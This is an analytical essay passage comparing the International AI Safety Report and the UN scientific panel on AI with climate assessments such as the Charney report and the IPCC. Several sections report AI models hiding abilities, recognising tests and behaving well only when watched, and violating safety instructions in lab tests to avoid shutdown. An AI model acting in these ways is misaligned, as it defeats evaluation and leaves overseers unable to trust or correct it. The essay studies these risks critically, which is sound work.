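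The 2026 report was narrower than the interim report, which had covered biased decisions, jobs, copyright, privacy and the environment as well as loss of control. It concentrated on what it called "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI. It was presented as a complement to assessments of broader concerns such as human rights and fairness, including the United Nations panel's assessments.

The advisory panel for the 2026 edition had nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. China, Britain and the European Union supported the edition. The United States had supported the previous edition but did not support this one, although American researchers still took part. Support never implied agreement with the findings, so the lack of US support is not evidence that the US government found a scientific error. It matters because most of the leading AI companies are American,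 and the US government is better placed than any other to make them share what they know.

### Loss of control from 2024 to 2026

The 2024 report defined loss of control as a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. It reported broad agreement that existing systems posed no significant risk of this kind because they could do too little on their own. Experts disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. They had no agreed method for estimating the probability.

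Much of the evidence was theoretical. In mathematical models, many idealised agents that plan well enough gather resources and resist being switched off, as the idea of instrumental convergence predicts. The International AI Safety Report pointed out that most of these models assign the agent's goal at random, while real developers can influence the goals their systems acquire.

Experiments weakly supported the theory. Chatbots changed their stated opinions to match those of their users, which won them more approval. In a few case studies, systems learned without prompting to mislead others because it helped them achieve a goal. However, some newer and more capable systems had been easier to control than older ones because of better training, so the writers could not say whether control would become harder or easier.

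They also distinguished loss of control from catastrophe. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread in ways nobody can reverse, without causing the internet to collapse. In the scenarios that worried researchers most, an agent would also be good at skills such as hacking, persuasion or AI research. In 2024, AI had only limited ability in these areas.

The International AI Safety Report cited the one-sentence statement of May 2023, signed by several hundred AI researchers, as a sign of concern. It added two qualifications that the statement lacks: the statement does not explicitly mention loss of control, and scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

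| Report | Systems of the time | Future likelihood | Evidence it stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | No significant risk | Experts disagree | Mathematical models and early experiments |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Lack the necessary abilities | Experts disagree | Modest progress in programming, using computers and evading oversight |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Still lack them, but are improving | Experts disagree | Models more often recognise when they are in a test |
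| United Nations panel, July 2026 | Current oversight is inadequate | Rises as agents gain autonomy; no range of opinion | Models break instructions in laboratory tests to avoid shutdown |

In 2025 the International AI Safety Report narrowed its definition of loss of control to cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. A system that people could not restrain for a day, but could then shut down, would no longer count. The report's central judgement stayed the same through both full editions, even as it reported more of the abilities a system would need to escape control. The United Nations report made a larger change.

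### How the United Nations chose its panel

In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 established the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. Each year the panel must summarise research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, without prescribing policy. The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. The interim report of 2024 had also left out autonomous weapons, on the grounds that other forums dealt with them.

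After an open call for candidates, the secretary-general proposed 40 people for the panel, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American delegation objected that the panel went beyond the proper role of the United Nations and argued that the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. European and Asian allies of the United States voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

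The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. American scientists joined despite their government's opposition. Most members are researchers in AI or fields that use it, but Bengio's co-chair, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. States created the panel and appointed its members but do not sit on it, so it is not intergovernmental in the way the IPCC is.

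The members first met in March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor, supported the work. Staff of the United Nations University helped draft the report and answered to the panel on its content.

### What the panel found on control and deception

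The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as the agents gain autonomy, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The panel's main reason is that nobody can reliably detect a model that is hiding its abilities or intentions. For example, a model might behave as its trainers wish only during training, or secretly pursue its own goal. To avoid shutdown, models have violated their safety instructions in laboratory tests.

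The panel also expected the growing use of AI in AI research to make loss of control more likely. On one set of research engineering tasks, agents outperformed people on work that took up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. AI developers were reportedly using AI to write 75 per cent of their new code.

Deception also weakens the evidence that a system is safe. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, a test exposes it nine times in ten, and harmless models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous (0.01 ÷ 0.91). If dangerous models recognise the test half the time and behave well, the test exposes only 45 per cent of them, and that chance rises to nearly 6 per cent (0.055 ÷ 0.955). These numbers are invented, and the panel gave no real ones, but they illustrate why researchers worry about a model that can tell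 when it is being tested, even if it has never done any harm.

The panel's job includes documenting scientific disagreement, but it did not report that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Someone who read only its report might think they agreed. Two years earlier, Bengio's other group had called the question "highly contentious", and researchers' answers to the AI Impacts survey still varied very widely in December 2024. The experiments on deception and shutdown are a good reason to take the danger more seriously than in 2024. They show that models can behave in these ways, usually in situations designed by researchers, but they do not show whether future systems could escape control in the real world.

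The panel handled employment better. It reported that employment had fallen by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It concluded that the same technology could have different effects in different countries. It also gave a range of economic forecasts, from a rise in productivity of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It could have presented the opinions on loss of control in the same way.

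The references are thin here too. The paragraph on loss of control in the panel's main findings cites no source. Elsewhere the panel claims that methods for retaining control remain underdeveloped, but it cites a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which cannot show the state of the field in 2026. It does cite more recent studies of deception and of models that recognise when they are being tested.

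Its most defensible claim is that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will not violate instructions. But we can infer little from this about how often agents will disobey or how much harm they will do. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), Bengio similarly said that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm. Ressa said in the same release that the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" were too high. The panel had warned of catastrophic outcomes but had not estimated the risk of extinction, so her remark is better read as an individual warning than as a finding of the panel.

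### The threshold for a finding

At the launch, Ressa explained how 40 people had agreed on a text. According to a United Nations transcript, she said that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on", meaning that members' concerns could go further than the text.

The report's disclaimer describes a looser agreement than Ressa does. It states that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that the panel does not expect any member to endorse every point. The two accounts cannot both be exactly right, and the difference affects how much authority a disputed sentence has. If every member accepted the sentence, a critic would have to explain why 40 people from 37 countries were all mistaken, but if only most did, the critic could fairly ask who objected and why.

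The panel also did not use a scale for uncertainty like the IPCC's. It wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and "may" could mean almost any probability above zero. A sceptic and an alarmed researcher could both accept that sentence, just as they could both accept the IPCC's 1990 finding on the causes of warming.

The panel gave examples of subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It did not know whether productivity gains on single tasks would add up to gains for a whole economy, or how far AI would help non-state groups cause a pandemic. It found little evidence on whether existing rules for AI work. There was no standard way to measure the energy and water that AI uses over its life cycle. Loss of control was not among the examples, although the panel wrote elsewhere that keeping agents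 controllable was an unsolved problem.

Much of the research the panel did have came from rich countries and concerned the use of AI in English. The panel warned that policies based on this research might not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

The International AI Safety Report said that governments face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to act, but by the time they have it, it may be too late. Verner Suomi had made the same point about the oceans in his foreword to the Charney report. His argument rested on a physical delay that oceanographers could estimate, whereas the argument about AI depends on how fast companies will improve their systems, which nobody can predict well. Bengio acknowledged this uncertainty at the launch, saying that some people in the companies thought AI might be able to take over AI research within 18 months to two years, but that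 he was agnostic.

### How the procedures compare with the IPCC's

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | United Nations panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of experts | Scientists on the bureau choose authors, mostly from nominees | Governments nominate advisers, but not the writers | Secretary-general proposes; General Assembly appoints |
| Outside review | Experts, then governments and experts | Advisory panel and some invited organisations | None described for the preliminary report |
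| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None | None |
| Dissent | Chapters describe rival views; governments can have objections recorded | Advisers can have differing views printed | No differing views printed |
| Frequency | Several years between full assessments | About once a year, with updates | Once a year, with briefs on single subjects |
| Evidence from companies | Minor | Extensive, partly marked | Extensive, not marked |

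The IPCC's two rounds of review take about sixteen weeks, longer than the three months in which the United Nations panel did all its work. Ressa said the writing took only about a month and a half. The panel described its preliminary report as a basis for wider consultation with outside experts, so most of the checking will come after publication. Until then, readers have no reviewers' comments and replies like those that let outsiders follow an argument over an IPCC chapter.

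There is good reason to produce these assessments quickly. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks become roughly three to eight times as long in a year. An assessment that took as long as the IPCC's would describe systems that hardly anyone still used. The interim report shows how quickly such a text can become outdated. In May 2024, it could still describe AI agents as having only very limited capabilities.

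The AI Safety Report allows more room for dissent in one respect than the IPCC, which has no minority reports. In 2024 Bengio and the secretariat showed the advisory panel a nearly final draft and offered to print any remaining differences. Only one of the 32 members, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, accepted. He thought the tone too negative and feared that policymakers would take less notice if the outlook seemed bleak whatever they did. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

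The other 31 members' silence does not mean they agreed. The contributors wrote that they still disagreed on several questions, "minor and major", but did not say who held which view. The offer also went only to the advisers, not to the writers who weighed the evidence. A writer who thought a chapter was exaggerated had to persuade colleagues or give way.

Evidence held by companies is a harder problem. Governments and universities run most of the thermometers, satellites and models that climate scientists rely on, but AI developers know far more about their systems than anyone else and design many of the safety tests themselves. Government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that, without independent testing, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

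The panel's own report illustrates the difficulty. To show how dangerous AI has become in cyberattacks, it describes how Anthropic's Mythos model found software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, one for 27 years. The sources it names here are mostly Anthropic's announcement and a post by engineers at Mozilla, who had used the model to check their web browser. Mozilla could confirm the flaws in its own product, so the evidence does not come only from Anthropic. But an outside scientist could not have run the same test without Anthropic's permission.

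Ressa wanted official statisticians and independent evaluators to have access to company data in a form that protects users' privacy. Bengio argued for more public funding of research outside the companies. Either change would help later assessments, but the panel has no power to make them.

### Are the two assessments independent of each other?

Bengio leads both projects. Hoda Heidari, Balaraman Ravindran and Teresa Ludermir, who contributed to the interim report, now sit on the United Nations panel. Amandeep Gill, whom the United Nations nominated to the interim report's advisory panel, coordinates the United Nations panel's secretariat. The United Nations panel cites the 2026 AI Safety Report for some of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the dependence on developers' goodwill.

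Some overlap between the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel is to be expected, since the number of specialists is limited and the panel ought to read the earlier report. But this overlap makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Similarly, the academies that endorsed the IPCC in 2001 added their authority to its findings without repeating the work.

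Bengio, who chairs the report, has signed several of the public warnings about AI, so a critic could suspect him of overstating the danger. Historians suspected William Nierenberg of understating the danger of climate change in the 1983 synthesis. The best protection is a record of drafts, comments and replies that outsiders can examine. The presence of Narayanan and Kapoor helps, but a list of names doesn't show whose arguments prevailed.

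Rishi Bommasani, who criticizes the AI Safety Report for reviewing evidence without forming a consensus, also worked on it, as one of the sixteen writers of the interim report. In 2024 the contributors hoped only to move "closer towards consensus" and described research on general-purpose AI as "not yet settled science". The United Nations panel does claim a consensus, but its members agreed on a text in three months, and outsiders cannot see how much bargaining that took.

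### Should the panel make recommendations?

Reporters at the launch pressed the co-chairs about the lack of advice. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before their release. Another, from the news agency AFP, said the IPCC had spent years describing the science without success, and asked whether a panel that could not recommend anything would have the same limits.

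Bengio replied that scientists should keep facts separate from preferences, because mixing the two compromises the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries, and said that people who had seen it had advised the AI panel to separate science from policy. Members remained free to campaign as individuals. Ressa added that a report without recommendations could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

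The comparison with the IPCC is slightly confused on both sides. The IPCC is also supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and delegates in Madrid in 1995 fought over the wording of a scientific finding, so leaving out recommendations would not have prevented that fight. The AI panel avoids such a session because governments do not approve its text.

This protects the findings from being watered down, but it also means that no government has committed itself to anything in the AI panel's report, and the United States voted against the panel. By contrast, Saudi Arabia could hardly say after the IPCC's Madrid meeting that it had never accepted a discernible human influence on climate, because its delegates had been at the meeting. Jean Ripert also credited the IPCC with educating officials by involving them in its work. The AI panel's nearest equivalent is its meetings with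 member states. At one in New York on 19 June, Bengio said, delegates asked many questions about concentrated power and about countries that cannot build advanced AI themselves.

The panel's report also included some advice. It said that action was needed on AI agents, that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the design of platforms and not just individual posts. It called a platform based at the United Nations "one promising option" for continuing talks. These suggestions may well be sensible, but each involves a judgement about what governments should want, which Bengio said was not the panel's business. The interim report was stricter and did not comment on which policies would be appropriate.

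The General Assembly intended governments to discuss such questions at the Global Dialogue. The United Nations scheduled the first Dialogue for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva, five days after the launch, which left delegations little time for their own experts to study the report. More than 30 panel members were due to attend and answer questions.

The first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page says the next annual report will inform the second dialogue, in New York in May of that year. In the meantime, the panel plans to issue briefs on pressing subjects, which may include child safety, the environment and whether rules for AI have any effect.

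## Where the climate and AI histories match and where they differ

The United Nations panel on AI wrote its first report in three months, and no government had to approve the text. In both respects it was closer to the Charney panel of 1979 than to the IPCC. The comparison questions cover these points for three climate cases and three AI cases.

| | Charney report, 1979 | Hansen's testimony, 1988 | IPCC report, 2001 | Statement on extinction risk, May 2023 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | United Nations panel on AI, July 2026 |
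|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it? | White House science office, and probably a senator | A Senate committee | Member governments | Nobody; a non-profit wrote it | Governments at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly |
| Who chose the authors? | National Academy of Sciences | He spoke for himself | Scientists on the bureau, mostly from nominees | Signatories chose to join | Governments named advisers, but not the writers | Secretary-general proposed; General Assembly appointed |
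| What did they claim? | Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C | The greenhouse effect is already changing the climate | Greenhouse gases likely caused most recent warming | Reducing extinction risk should be a global priority | Systems cannot yet escape control; experts disagree about the future | The risk of losing control grows with autonomy |
| On what evidence? | Basic physics and two families of models | Temperature record and his group's model | Several models, longer records, fingerprint studies | None cited | Published research; company sources partly marked | Published research; company sources not marked |
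| Who reviewed it? | The academy, by procedures its climate board called hurried | Reviewers saw the modelling study, not the statement | Experts, then governments and experts | Nobody | Advisory panel and invited organisations | No outside reviewers described |
| How did they record dissent? | None recorded | Colleagues objected afterwards | Chapters set out rival views | People could only decline to sign | Advisers could have differing views printed | No differing views printed |
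| Who endorsed it? | The academy published it | Nobody | Governments, then sixteen academies | The signatories | Some governments supported it without adopting its findings | Its members, in "broad consensus" |

### What the two histories share

The people who gave the best-known warnings went further than most of their colleagues would. When Hansen told senators that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate, few climate scientists would have said so in public, and surveys still found them divided three years later. Hinton and Bengio signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, about equal numbers of researchers put the chance of such an outcome at 1 per cent or less and at 25 per cent or more. In both fields, governments asked for a review while experts still disagreed.

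In both histories, a few people also worked on the warnings, the assessments and the institutions. Bert Bolin sat on Charney's panel, edited the assessment for the 1985 Villach conference, joined the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases and became the first chairman of the IPCC. Bengio signed three of the four main statements on AI, led the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and co-chairs the United Nations panel. Several other people from Mila, the Montreal research institute he founded, contributed to the panel's report, according to the institute.

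Bengio and Bolin are only partly comparable. Bolin rose through committees and chaired the IPCC, while the most famous climate warning came from Hansen, who never chaired it. Bengio has both warned about AI and chaired the AI assessments, so critics can use his warnings to argue against the assessments.

These similarities are weak evidence about where AI is heading. Outspoken experts, divided colleagues and official reviews are common when scientists suspect a new danger, whether or not it turns out to be serious. In the early 1970s some scientists thought dust and smog might cool the planet, and their colleagues disagreed about that too. Someone looking only at how scientists behaved in 1972 could not have told whether the concern about cooling or the one about warming would last. Warming became the consensus because the evidence for it accumulated.

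### Has AI had its "Villach moment"?

*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article written in late 2024 for the OECD's AI policy website, suggests that AI has already had its equivalent of the Villach meetings of 1980 and 1985, although nobody can yet say which event it was. Its candidates are the release of ChatGPT, the open letters on existential risk, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley, and an incident in which a chatbot declared its love for a journalist.

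None of these candidates closely matches the 1985 Villach conference. The scientists at Villach had an assessment in front of them, and Franz found that their advice changed there more than the science did. The open letters on AI had experts but no assessment, and the other two non-governmental candidates had neither. At Bletchley, governments asked for an assessment, so that meeting is more like the World Meteorological Organization's 1987 resolution, which led to the IPCC.

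The United Nations AI panel, which first met in 2026, is a closer match. Its 40 members, like the 89 people at Villach, took part as individuals, discussed a written assessment and strayed into policy advice. But some people at Villach changed their minds, and Thomas Malone did so publicly. The panel's report does not show whether its discussions changed any member's mind.

The same article contrasts the IPCC, which "took nearly a decade to launch", with predictions by some people in the industry that human-level AI could arrive in three years. The decade is roughly right counting from the 1980 Villach meeting, but governments took only about three years to get from the 1987 resolution to the first IPCC report. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) traces the United Nations AI panel to an advisory body that the secretary-general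 created in 2023. Governments accepted that body's proposal for a panel in September 2024, and the panel published less than two years later, after Costa Rica and Spain led negotiations over the terms.

Governments therefore moved at a fairly similar speed once they had decided to act. The histories differ more in the scientific evidence available beforehand. When the IPCC first met, scientists had been measuring the rise in carbon dioxide for about thirty years and had given the same range for its effect on temperature since 1979.

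### A quantity that rival groups could estimate

Charney's panel could write a useful report quickly because it had one quantity to estimate, the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Manabe's and Hansen's groups had both calculated it, so the panel could compare their results in degrees and look for the causes of the difference. Later researchers could test the estimate against observations.

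AI risk has no agreed counterpart. If one researcher puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent and another at 50 per cent, they may disagree about how capable systems will become, whether such systems would seek power, or whether engineers could stop them, and the two numbers alone are not enough to tell which. When diplomats were drafting the terms of the United Nations panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a working group whose tasks would include producing an agreed definition of risk.

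Official definitions of AI have changed too. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives" instead.

This difference is easy to exaggerate. Climate sensitivity does not measure danger either, such as how many people a flood will kill. Charney's panel asked what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, which let it leave out the human choices it could not predict. AI researchers can also ask conditional questions, such as how much damage an agent of a given ability could do to a country's computer networks, but they have no such question that both worried and sceptical experts accept as central.

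In both fields, governments created institutions before experts agreed on everything. They founded the IPCC while scientists still disagreed about whether people had caused the warming observed so far, though most already accepted that more carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and roughly by how much. Governments commissioned the first international AI assessment eight months after the pause letter and created the United Nations AI panel less than two years after that. AI experts still disagreed about whether loss of control was likely at all, and Computer Weekly led its story on the 2024 interim report with their disagreements.

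A body that wants to announce a consensus at this stage risks doing so while there is still little evidence. The risk is smaller for a body that records who disagrees and why. Similarly, according to the article on the OECD's site, experts could begin by agreeing on what they do not know.

### Changing systems and private evidence

Climate scientists can still use a laboratory measurement from 1979 because carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation the same way it did then. Measurements of AI systems, however, go out of date, so an accurate finding that AI lacks some ability can be wrong by the time governments discuss it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose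 from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

Companies also control far more of the evidence. According to the panel, the private sector produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025. Companies employ many of the people who could check those models, too. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* reports that 42 per cent of people with new AI doctorates stayed in universities in 2011, but fewer than 20 per cent did in 2022, when more than 70 per cent went to industry.

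In 1979, the two leading groups of climate modellers worked for the US government, and climate scientists could use records from public weather stations. With those records, Tom Karl and Phil Jones could find and measure an error in Hansen's record of American temperatures. An outsider who suspects a similar error in an AI company's safety tests usually needs the company's help to check.

### Could capability scores or incidents fill the gap?

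METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures the length of the software and research tasks they can complete on their own, defined as the time a human expert would take. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reproduces an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which this length doubled every 6.6 months until October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. Epoch AI also combines roughly 40 tests into one index, which rose by 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.3 points a year afterwards.

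These measures have some of the advantages of climate sensitivity. Researchers can place systems from rival companies on one scale, and new systems can prove a predicted trend wrong. But a capability score is more like the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air than the warming it causes. By 1961 Charles Keeling's measurements showed that the concentration was rising, but they could not show whether a doubling would warm the planet by half a degree or by five. Charney's panel later estimated that warming. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the harm an AI system will cause from its capabilities. A system that can do a month of unsupervised work might cause great damage or very little, depending on what it tends to do, who uses it and how good the defences are.

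The scores are also less trustworthy than Keeling's measurements. A model may have memorised the answers during training, and the best models now get almost full marks on a growing number of tests. A model may also detect that it is being tested and not show its dangerous abilities, a problem that does not arise when measuring carbon dioxide.

Incident records describe actual harm. The OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology maintain databases of AI incidents, and the European Union will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious ones. However, the number of incidents in a database also depends on how many are reported. If the share reported rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the count triples even if the number of actual incidents stays the same.

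Climate scientists had a similar problem when cities grew up around weather stations, and they could correct for it by comparing urban stations with rural ones. To correct an incident count, researchers would need to know how many people use AI and for what. Companies hold most of that information, and when a model is free to download, even its developer cannot see how people use it.

Even a complete record of AI incidents would not show how likely a catastrophe is, because nobody knows how the number of ordinary accidents relates to that chance. The 0.4°C of warming that Hansen described in 1988 was an early part of the same process that could eventually produce 3°C, but bad medical advice from a chatbot is not an early stage of losing control of AI. The absence of catastrophes so far is also weak evidence that the chance is low. If the chance were the same every year, three years without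 a catastrophe would be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with an annual chance as high as 63 per cent, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is more relevant than most incidents, but a single case cannot establish a rate.

Researchers might learn more by combining the two approaches. They could measure how often agents break their instructions as tasks get longer, which would begin to connect ability with harm. The result would still cover only behaviour that a test can provoke.

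### Proposals for an AI counterpart to the IPCC

Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, argued for an AI counterpart to the IPCC in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023). Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out principles for the panel's design. Two of the proposal's seven authors, Suleyman and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, ran companies whose products the panel would have assessed. The IPCC, by contrast, grew out of a compromise among US government agencies.

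Bommasani proposes that AI researchers form a consensus themselves, through the NeurIPS conference. He suggests three inexpensive trials: a working group that meets throughout the year, a conference track for papers that survey researchers' views or analyse conflicting evidence, and public debates accompanied by surveys. His example questions are much narrower than whether AI could cause human extinction. The European Union's AI Act requires some developers to test their models by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed what those methods are. They also disagree about whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to its risk. The Biden administration nevertheless required developers to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

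Charney's success with a narrow question supports this approach. Bommasani reasonably answers people who think AI researchers are too divided by pointing out that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached a consensus through sustained effort. The climate record gives less support to the choice of host. The US Department of Energy rejected the Villach report because government officials had not prepared it, and the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases was just as remote from officials. A conference of academics and company researchers would probably have the same trouble unless a body that governments recognised took up its findings.

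He also concedes that seeking consensus can lead people to play down extreme outcomes, the subject AI experts disagree about most. NeurIPS could therefore settle some useful questions about tests and thresholds but make no progress on the question that prompted the public warnings.

Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, argue that no single body can do the whole job. Their paper followed a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. A process that involves every government will be slow, they point out, and one that insists on peer-reviewed research will miss the latest information, which companies hold. They recommended two separate bodies:

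- The United Nations would run a broad process modelled on the IPCC, in which scientists and governments wrote reports together over several years.
- Independent scientists would write an annual report on the risks of the most advanced systems. The OECD, the International Science Council or a network of national AI safety institutes could host it.

Bommasani warns that parallel efforts can fragment a consensus, and climate history includes one case where they did and one where they did not. In 1983 the US academy and the Environmental Protection Agency published reports within two days of each other, and the Reagan administration cited the academy's report to dismiss the agency's. In 2001 the National Research Council reviewed the IPCC's main finding for a skeptical White House and supported the finding. The 1983 reports made different assumptions and did not address each other, while the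 council examined the IPCC's conclusions directly. Two bodies are probably an advantage if each has to respond to the other's findings. Pouget and colleagues want the two bodies to share advisers and staff, but not to depend on each other so much that one can delay the other.

The United Nations chose a different design, in which governments appoint the panel but do not approve its text. This is closer to the design of its committee on atomic radiation. Pouget and colleagues had thought that model less suitable for AI because radiation science is fairly stable, the committee avoids economic questions, and only 31 countries sit on it. As a result of the United Nations' choice, two groups of scientists now write annual reports that overlap considerably, and no body negotiates findings on AI with governments.

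That is a loss, because a government finds it harder to disown a sentence its delegates accepted. Governments can also take part before there is a firm scientific conclusion. In 1990 IPCC delegates agreed on a text that left the cause of the observed warming open, and later reports could build on it. But the IPCC's members have failed since 2024 to agree on a timetable for their next reports, and AI would probably be harder to agree on. The United States voted against the AI panel, and it has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. If the panel's text had needed American consent, there might have been no report.

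In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Chatonsky (2026), who invests in and advises AI companies, calls for an intergovernmental panel on AI that would report about every six months. He does not mention the panel that the United Nations had already appointed. An intergovernmental panel would find it hard to report that often. The IPCC's outside reviews alone take about sixteen weeks, and reviews of that length would leave about ten weeks for choosing authors, writing, revising and getting governments to agree.

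### The case against an IPCC for AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, written soon after the Bletchley summit, rejects the IPCC model altogether. The institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, repeats the criticisms that IPCC reports are too pessimistic, that the panel's scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their ideology. It also fears that an AI panel might gain the power to approve new AI systems before companies could sell them.

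The charge of pessimism has some support in the case of the IPCC's summaries. The National Research Council found that the 2001 summary had a somewhat more worrying emphasis than the full report. PJ Media's *The IPCC Exaggerates Climate Catastrophe* (2026) describes a preliminary paper by Galiani and colleagues, who used three language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matching claims and found a similar bias across all six IPCC assessments. PJ Media is a conservative site and relies on an account by a long-standing critic of the IPCC, and language models may misjudge how extreme a technical sentence is. Still, the result is consistent with the council's finding.

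The IPCC's projections are not consistently alarmist. Its 1990 temperature projection was too high, and its later sea level projection was too low. Pouget and colleagues mention the opposite accusation, that the need for political compromise makes IPCC reports too optimistic.

The criticisms about conformity and selection are less persuasive. Richard Lindzen was a lead author of the IPCC's 2001 report despite his doubts, and reviewers got a sceptical paper cited although Phil Jones had written that he would keep it out. Governments nominate IPCC authors, but scientists on the bureau choose them. The warning about packed teams applies more to the United Nations panel on AI, because governments vote on its members. The IPCC has never acquired the power to approve new products, and the AI panel's mandate does not even let it prescribe policy.

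The Competitive Enterprise Institute could have made a better argument about timing. When governments founded the IPCC, scientists already had good reason to expect substantial warming, and later evidence confirmed it. A permanent body that assesses a danger has some incentive to keep finding one, because its budget and standing depend on the subject. Many critics of the AI warnings expect the danger from AI to be small, and the IPCC's history cannot show how such a body would behave in that case.
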